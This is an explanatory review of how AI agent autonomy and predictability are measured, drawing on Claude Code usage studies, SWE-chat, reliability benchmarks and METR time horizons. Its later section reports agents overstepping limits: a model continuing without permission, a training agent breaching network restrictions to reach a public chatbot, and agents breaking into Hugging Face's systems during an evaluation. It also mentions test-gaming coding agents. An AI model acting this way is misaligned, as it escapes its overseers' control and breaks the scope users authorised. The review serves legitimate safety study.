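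Here *H_a* stands for the human actions in the table, *O_a* for the observed actions, and *T* for the length of the observation. The sums in effect join each set of actions into a sequence, and *ε* is the edit distance between the two sequences. In its simplest form, this is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one sequence into the other. A score below 2 means level 1, 2.0 to 2.9 means level 2, and so on up to level 5. Pittman treats the result as a minimum because an observer can't tell what else the machine might be able to do.

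Any departure from human behaviour raises the score, even if it doesn't reflect greater independence. If a person at a junction brakes, turns left and accelerates, a driverless car that does the same has an edit distance of 0 and gets level 1. Another car brakes, accelerates, brakes, accelerates and brakes again before it turns left and accelerates. Its four extra actions put it at level 4, but a nervous learner with an instructor beside her could get the same score.

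So the formula can count noise as autonomy, much as Ebert and Wegner's participants mistook one for the other. As written, it also doesn't adjust for length, so a long drive would tend to score higher than a short one. Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and reports no test of it.

Pittman's review of earlier measures includes a more promising one from Meakin (2021). It subtracts the number of times a supervisor stepped in from the number of changes in a machine's surroundings, then divides by the number of changes. If the surroundings changed 20 times and the supervisor stepped in 3 times, the machine handled 17 of 20 changes, or 85%, without help. This requires a record of human interventions, which the maker of a software agent will often have but a soldier watching a drone won't.

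### How long an agent works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses such records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which lets other companies build Anthropic's models into their software. In Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, it asked a question, or the user interrupted it.

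The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it declined because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work.

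A 45-minute turn can be good evidence that an agent worked for 45 minutes without help. But turn length is an awkward measure of independence because it also depends on speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. If generating text took up all of a 50-minute turn, fast mode would cut it to 20 minutes, although the agent would do the same work with the same lack of supervision. An agent that divides a job among several helpers also finishes sooner, and one that hangs takes longer. Anthropic accepts that the measure is imperfect for reasons like these. (METR's time horizon, which people often compare with such figures, measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs.)

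Anthropic also argues that the increase was too smooth to come only from better models, which would have caused a sharp jump at each release. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. Their use would then change gradually even if the model improved suddenly.

### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

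Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how users supervise, although automatic approval gives the agent more independence and an interruption takes some back. A developer who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets commands run without her approval, interrupting is her main way of correcting the agent while it works.

This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. They may also have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. The curve starts with everyone who signed up but ends with only these very heavy users.

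Researchers outside Anthropic can now check some of these figures. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They compared only the Claude Code sessions, about 69% of the data, with Anthropic's results.

| | Anthropic's study | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
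| 99.9th-percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 4.5% |
| More common way for work to stop early | Claude asks for clarification | The user interrupts |

Both studies found that most turns are very short and that a few last most of an hour. Their findings differ on how often Claude, rather than the user, stops the work. Anthropic reported that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, a gap that Baumann and colleagues call surprising. The gap may come from differences in the users, the dates or how each team classified a question. Until someone explains it, claims about how readily Claude limits its own independence need caution.

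SWE-chat also shows that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. The rate was similar in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Measuring only who wrote the code would therefore overstate the agent's independence in these sessions, because users often asked it to try again.

Neither dataset shows whether people checked the actions they approved. To find out, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. It also recommends a test in which evaluators insert proposals with a serious mistake, see whether reviewers notice, and block the actions before they take effect.

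Code inspection can't detect rubber-stamping. Even if a developer missed every planted mistake, the agent's code would still have the setting "always", which gets the lowest autonomy score for human involvement.

### Rating a million tool calls

Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it can't reliably link separate requests from its API customers. For API use, the researchers studied single tool calls, such as a search or a file edit. They took a random sample of 998,481 calls and had Claude rate each one from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk.

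A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it appeared to be operating independently. Claude considered the context of each call, including the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. Some of the results were:

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
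|---|---|---|
| Security testing that disguised the theft of credentials as ordinary development | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Checking a system's health and status | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending reminders to people invited to a meeting | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |

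Health checks and meeting reminders have some of the highest autonomy scores, although both are routine. Someone with the calendar could predict nearly every reminder. The study didn't measure predictability, so this is an inference from the cluster descriptions, but it is good evidence that independence and predictability occur together in deployed agents, as in the earlier example of a scheduled monitoring agent.

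The high scores for routine work are also weak evidence that Claude, the rater, did not treat surprising behaviour as a sign of autonomy. People tend to do this, and a rater that did so should have given health checks a low score.

The scores are imprecise because Claude used its general judgment, without fixed criteria for each point on the scale. A score of 8 doesn't mean twice as much autonomy as a score of 4, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions. Anthropic left the criteria open so that the ratings could reflect considerations the researchers hadn't anticipated, but this makes it harder to know why one cluster scored higher than another.

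The ratings have other limits:

- They cover only Anthropic's models. Agents from other companies might behave differently, and their customers might supervise them differently.
- The rater is the provider's own model, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They validated the ratings against internal data where they could.
- Claude overestimated human involvement. It found a person in the loop in some way for 73% of calls. When it found nobody, it was almost always right, but it sometimes counted a person who wasn't there, for example because the agent was moderating a message that someone had written. The true share is therefore probably lower.
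- The sample counts calls rather than agents. If one agent makes 500 edits to finish a job and another sends a single email, the first contributes 500 times as many calls.
- Some of the actions may not be real. The researchers couldn't tell whether a trade went through, and they believe that many of the apparent data thefts were safety tests.

A person may also review the work later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic can't see. The agent would then look more independent than it is, so errors can push the ratings in either direction.

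The API data also show less human involvement in harder work. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve several hundred steps. The riskiest step in a long job may therefore get less attention than a trivial edit, although only 0.8% of all the calls appeared irreversible.

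### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) tries to measure who decided what to do in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Turn length and approval settings don't show this, because a user might specify every detail in one long message and then leave for an hour, or ask vaguely for "something better" and watch the agent closely.

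A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. It sorted the decisions into planning (what to do, which approach to take and when the work is finished) and execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

This measures independence better than elapsed time does because it separates the aims of the work from the means. It rightly gives no single score for autonomy, since the agent depends heavily on people for its plans but very little for its methods. Under Luck and d'Inverno's definition, which requires an agent to generate its own goals, the 70% figure for plans matters more than the 20% figure for methods.

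The study also counted Claude's actions after each user message, which averaged about ten but sometimes exceeded a hundred. Claude took about 16 actions per message when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions. The number of actions is therefore only a rough guide to who makes the decisions, since Claude takes several actions per message even when the user decides most of how the work is done.

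Claude did more work per message for users with more expertise in the task, taking about five actions for those it rated as novices and about 12 for experts. Much of that gap seems to reflect differences in their work. After the researchers adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions for experts than for novices, whereas the unadjusted number more than doubles.

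The classification depends on a model's reading of the transcript and on someone's choice of what counts as a meaningful decision. If the model listed every variable name as a decision, Claude's share of execution decisions would rise. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which programs start Claude Code without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and agents are probably most independent there.

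### Agents inside companies

Coding tools for individual developers may not be representative of agents in general. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, carried out between April and November 2025. The participants build agents for banks, hospitals, technology companies and other organisations. The paper concentrates on the 86 survey responses about agents in pilot or full use.

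Most of these agents had limited autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used workflows whose structure developers had set in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It chooses only how to complete each stage. Just one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

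The teams said they limited the steps for several reasons, including the difficulty of the problems and the variability of the agents' plans. They gave up some independence partly to make the agents more predictable, which is the trade-off we would expect if predictable and autonomous were opposite ends of a line. But the meeting-reminder agents show that this trade-off isn't universal. It applies when the work is open-ended enough for the agent's plan to vary.

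Pan and colleagues recruited developers largely through their own professional contacts and events, and the answers are self-reported. They ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also ended in late 2025, and agents have changed a good deal since.

Newer evidence suggests that people are delegating more, at least in some settings. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once. Task length measures difficulty, so this rise doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the work. The number of agents running at once is a better indicator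 of supervision, because one person can't watch three agents closely at the same time. Measures based on a single agent's turns would miss this parallel use.

The tools have also become more powerful. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked 177,000 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Tools that change something, rather than just read or reason, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This is a rise in what the code-inspection study calls impact, and it could happen even if people approved every change.

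Companies' willingness to remove human review may have fallen recently. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may mean that different people answered. The question also combines what companies do with what they plan to do, so it can't show how many agents lost permission to act alone.

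### What counts as an intervention

Several of these measures track human intervention, but in different ways. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, developers report how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes. In Claude Code, a question from the agent ends the turn, so an afternoon's work with ten questions would look like many short periods of independent work.

A team that runs the whole experiment can count interventions more strictly. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory. A human operator grants it autonomy with an agreed phrase, and from then on any message from the operator, however minor, counts as an intervention. The only exception is a message resent without new content after a technical outage. Active time runs until the agent reaches its conclusion, excluding time spent waiting for the operator.

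*MatHarness* (2026), which covers an agent for materials science, instead divides interventions into two kinds:

$$H = H_{\text{cap}} + H_{\text{run}}$$

*H_cap* counts corrections that the researchers turned into permanent rules or skills, such as a rule against disrupting other people's jobs on shared computers. *H_run* counts the oversight that each new run still needs, and the paper treats this as the true measure of continuing autonomy. If people stepped in 12 times and turned 9 of the corrections into rules, *H_run* would be 3.

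The distinction is useful because a new employee also needs more instruction in the first week, but it assumes that the saved rules will cover later work. If every new project needs nine new corrections, calling them one-off makes the agent look far more independent than it is. Running several more projects would show whether *H_cap* falls towards zero.

Investigators who look back at an accident have much less information. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts reported failures into only two bands, low and high autonomy, because reports rarely describe details such as approval settings consistently. It puts an agent in the high band if the agent took the lead while the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed. An agent that waits for approval can therefore be in the high band, although it would be at level 5 of 10 on the older scale of decision-making.

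*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses finer categories and bases them on the authority the agent exercised during the incident, not the most its maker advertised. Replit's coding agent counts as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task a user had given it, even though it issued several consequential commands without separate approval. A social-media bot from 2022 counts as fully autonomous because it chose and published text in a continuous loop without anyone checking. The bot was probably much less capable than the coding agent, so this classification separates independence from capability better than most of the scales do.

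### Model, user and product

Anthropic concludes from its February study that an agent's autonomy in use depends on its model, its user and the design of the product. The model can stop to ask a question, the user can switch off approval, and the product determines whether approval is on by default. Anthropic argues that tests before release therefore can't fully describe an agent's autonomy.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision. The two accounts are partly about different things. A designer decides how much an agent may do alone, and the way people use the agent determines how much of that freedom it exercises. Two developers with identical copies of Claude Code can supervise it very differently, and inspecting the product would not show which of them reads the commands before approving them.

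How much each party contributes to an agent's autonomy varies with the deployment. Once a company has set up a meeting-reminder agent, there may be no user whose trust could grow, so the design determines almost all of the agent's autonomy. The same is largely true of the insurance agent with its fixed stages. Anthropic's conclusion fits interactive tools like Claude Code best, and its strongest evidence comes from such tools.

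Even in Claude Code, the study can't show how much of the change came from the model, the user or the product, because all three changed at once. To separate them, Anthropic could run an experiment that turns automatic approval on by default for a random half of new users while keeping the model the same. If the two groups still used automatic approval at different rates after 750 sessions, the product's default would matter more than users' gradually growing trust.

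Anthropic also uses its conclusion to advise governments against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its data, many experienced users stop approving each action and interrupt more often, but it's unclear from the data whether those interruptions catch the mistakes that approval would have caught. Nearly a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. A better test of the advice would plant the same harmless mistakes in sessions where users approve every action and sessions where they interrupt when they see a need, then count how many mistakes the users stop in time.

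## Do AI agents become less predictable as they are given more autonomy?

A developer who stops approving each of her coding agent's actions has to rely on her predictions of what it will do. Agents tend to behave less consistently on longer tasks. Larger models are more predictable in some ways and less predictable in others. The main studies of reliability don't isolate the effect of removing supervision.

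The answer also depends on whether she wants to forecast if the agent will do the same thing when it gets the same bug again, if it will fix the bug, or if it will stay within its instructions. An agent can be predictable in one of these ways and not in the others. It might fix every bug but in a different way each time, or fail the same way every time. It might also fix bugs reliably by using passwords it has no permission to use.

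### Equal scores, unequal predictability

Suppose an agent succeeds at a job in 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

A company that runs this agent every night for eight nights will therefore have at least one failure more often than not. Another agent might have the same average because it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. For a task picked at random, the two compare like this:

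| | Succeeds by chance, 90% of the time | Always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| All eight attempts succeed | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight succeeds | Over 99.9% | 90% |

A developer who tests every fix and keeps one that works would do better with the agent whose results vary. If nobody checks the work, every failure counts, and the consistent agent is safer.

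The difference is even clearer when two agents both score 50%. One might always solve the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt. Someone who knows only the average score has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether either agent will succeed on its next attempt. Seeing one earlier attempt at the same task removes that uncertainty for the consistent agent but doesn't reduce it for the other. A user can therefore learn which tasks to give the consistent agent, but the other agent's past results don't help with that choice.

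### Why the same task can go differently

The most familiar cause of variation is sampling, the random choice of each next token (a short fragment of text). A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same text every time.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

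The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens has the higher probability.

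When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size did not affect the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

This variation isn't noise in the strict sense, because someone who knew every request on the server could in principle reproduce the answer exactly. It looks random to the user because she can't see the other requests.

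Small differences grow as the text gets longer. For an observer who knows only how often each version appeared, the choice between Queens and New York City has 0.07 bits of entropy, but the whole answer has at least 3.7 bits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this growth by running four small models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of graphics chips and batch sizes. For one model that writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens.

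A model that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. Using more digits in the calculations almost eliminated the variation on these problems for both models. The set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

The two accounts differ on the cause. Yuan and colleagues say that the order of additions depends on how the chip schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete, because the same calculation on the same chip with the same batch gives identical results. It says users see variation mainly because the load on the server keeps changing.

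An agent's surroundings add further variation. A website may change overnight, and once a coding agent has edited a file, everything it does later depends on that edit. If each step has a 1% chance of departing from the usual path, about 37% of runs will still be on that path after 100 steps. The others may still reach the same result, since there is often more than one way to fix a bug.

Some variation is useful, such as when a writer asks for ten slogans, but an accounts department usually wants an agent to classify the same invoice the same way each time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making language models fully deterministic, although it also cites research in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at a temperature of zero.

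### Fifteen models on repeated tasks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. The study left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

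They ran each task five times and measured how consistently each agent succeeded or failed:

$$c = (2p - 1)^2$$

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, and the agent's overall score is the average of *c* over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks would score 1. The agent with an even chance each time would score 0 over many runs, but it would average 0.2 over five, because a few runs can come out mostly the same by chance.

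Outcome consistency was low across the models, with agents often failing at tasks they had solved in another run. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA.

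GPT-5.5 was one of the newer models in the study. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page gives its scores, which run from 0 to 1 apart from accuracy:

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The consistency score combines three things: whether the agent succeeds each time, whether it takes similar actions, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 0.83 for the first of these, outcome consistency. If GPT-5.5 had a 79.5% chance of success on every task, this figure would be about 0.35 over many runs, or roughly 0.5 over a handful, so most of its failures must have been on the same tasks. An airline could find those tasks in advance and give them to staff.

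Robustness measures how much accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. To test it, the researchers made some tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the faults and new formats well, but many were still sensitive to wording. Such a model might respond differently to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", although a customer would expect the same response to both.

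The predictability score depends on how well the agent predicts its own success. After each task, the agent reports how confident it is, and its answer is compared with the result. Recent models' confidence matches their average success more closely than earlier models' did. Agents have also become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 reports higher confidence for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

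Because the confidence rating arrives after the work is done, it helps a user decide which finished work to check but not whether to give the agent the task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends a separate forecaster to estimate, before the system runs, whether it will succeed. For example, a data team could send a language model only the files that the forecaster predicts it will process correctly. The paper argues that people should put this kind of predictability ahead of performance.

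Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only a narrow range of work, because it used two benchmarks with one agent design for each. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those models had an extra source of variation. An agent that works best at a higher temperature may be less consistent in use than it was in the study.

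### Longer tasks and inconsistent errors

An agent can fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. If a model always picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, its error is all bias. If its answers are scattered among the options, much of the error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the error "incoherence", which runs from 0 (all bias) to 1 (all variance).

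The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer or took more actions. On one open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

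Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, even though models reason for longer about harder questions. When the researchers split the runs for each question at the median length, the longer runs were still more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same.

But the comparison doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. A mistake can make a run longer, as when a coding agent misreads a bug at step 5 and takes 80 steps instead of 40. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Letting an agent work for longer might therefore make it a little more consistent.

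Harder tasks don't always make agents less consistent either. Rabanser and colleagues found that as difficulty increased across GAIA's three levels, outcome consistency rose steadily for some models and fell steadily for others. An agent that fails every hard task still counts as perfectly consistent. But for most models, the cost of a run became harder to predict on complex tasks, partly because some models took many more actions on them.

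Combining several attempts reduces the variation. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, and the variance was inversely proportional to the group size. A coding agent could likewise write several fixes and keep the one that passes the most tests. This is much harder when an action has effects outside the computer, because an agent can't, for example, send several versions of an email and keep only the best one.

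### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known figure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

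$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success:

$$h_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/b}$$

If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. If *b* is 2, the 80% horizon is four hours. The smaller the gap between the two horizons, the more sharply success falls with task length, and the more accurately someone can forecast the result from how long the task takes a person.

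The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons doesn't measure consistency between runs. A model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks could complete the same half every time or have an even chance on each. Some of the gap may also come from poor estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this could lower the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though both figures are very uncertain. Horizons of eight and two hours would then become about 5.6 and 2.4 hours.

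According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the 80% figures have grown at a similar rate to the 50% figures, but they are for much shorter tasks. Witkin objects that both rely on unrealistic tasks. All of the tasks can be scored automatically, and few penalise mistakes. These are serious limits for anyone forecasting an agent's success in a job where one wrong payment matters.

The 2025 paper estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. For the same reason, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above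 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is weaker on work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

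A longer horizon makes success on a task of fixed length easier to forecast. If *b* is 1 and a model's 50% horizon grows from 8 hours to 32, its chance of completing an eight-hour task rises from 50% to 80%, and the uncertainty about the result falls from 1 bit to 0.72. But users who see the improvement may start giving the agent 32-hour tasks, where its chance of success is again 50%. An agent can therefore become more reliable at every task length without its results becoming easier for users to predict.

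### Larger models

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models generally do better on confidence, robustness and safety, but smaller models are often just as consistent or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem, such as fixing a bug, in more ways.

In experiments by Hägele and colleagues, the effect of model size on incoherence depended on the task. They compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a test of general knowledge. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. The length of a model's reasoning predicted its incoherence better than its size did.

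Higher incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become less predictable. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while variance falls, as in this invented example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The larger model varies less from run to run, but its incoherence is more than twice as high because its consistent errors have fallen even faster. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

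The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their experiments support only part of this. A large share of the errors on hard tasks was inconsistent, but the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training objectives matched the tasks reasonably well. They worry that consistent errors would dominate where the training objective is wrong. A coding agent that has learned to pass tests rather than fix bugs would be an example.

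Inconsistent behaviour doesn't rule out a goal, either, since a chess program can win by different moves in every game.

### Staying within instructions

An agent can complete its task and still do things that nobody authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and that it used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

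The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. For example, a coding agent that can't open a locked folder might stop and ask, or it might look for another way in. Training that rewards the agent for overcoming obstacles could make it more likely to succeed but also more likely to exceed its limits. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline while continuing to refine the underlying model.

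Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports another case that month, involving a different OpenAI model. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline exploited a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. OpenAI then paused tool use by its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

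Nobody has published how often the agent broke its limits in either case, so neither case shows how predictable the breaches were. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release, was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

A model that oversteps more often can also be harder to predict. Suppose one model carries out an unauthorised attack in 6% of runs and another in 30%. For someone who knows those rates, the entropy of whether the next run will include an attack is 0.33 bits for the first model and 0.88 bits for the second. But overstepping more often doesn't always make a model less predictable. If the second model attacked in every run, it would be much more dangerous, but the entropy would be zero.

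Newer models overstep less in at least one setting. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most recent models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the agents had to check customers' identities and make only authorised changes. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of tasks. The most common breach among all the models was a wrong charge or refund, which may be a mistake in arithmetic. Clear rules for a routine job may be easier to follow than the limits of more open-ended work.

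An agent's goal can sometimes explain an unexpected breach. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Less supervision

None of these studies varied supervision alone. Rabanser and colleagues compared models and working conditions, and Hägele and colleagues compared models and lengths of reasoning, but neither team ran the same agent with and without human approval. Records of real use can't isolate the effect of supervision either, because people who approve fewer actions may also have more experience or give their agents different work.

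Removing supervision could make an agent more or less predictable. A reviewer who blocks unusual actions makes the results more uniform, so they should vary more once she stops. But a reviewer can also add variation, because she may reject a command she approved earlier or give a vague correction that leads the agent to try something new. A scheduled agent that nobody interrupts could easily be more predictable than one with an inconsistent supervisor.

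To separate these effects, researchers could give one agent the same tasks many times under three conditions: it needs a person's approval for every action, it needs no approval, or it must ask a program that approves every request. A difference between the second and third conditions would show that asking for approval changes what the agent does. A difference between the first and third would show the effect of the reviewer's decisions. The researchers would need to measure repetition, success and scope separately, since a reviewer might prevent most breaches without making the agent better at fixing bugs.

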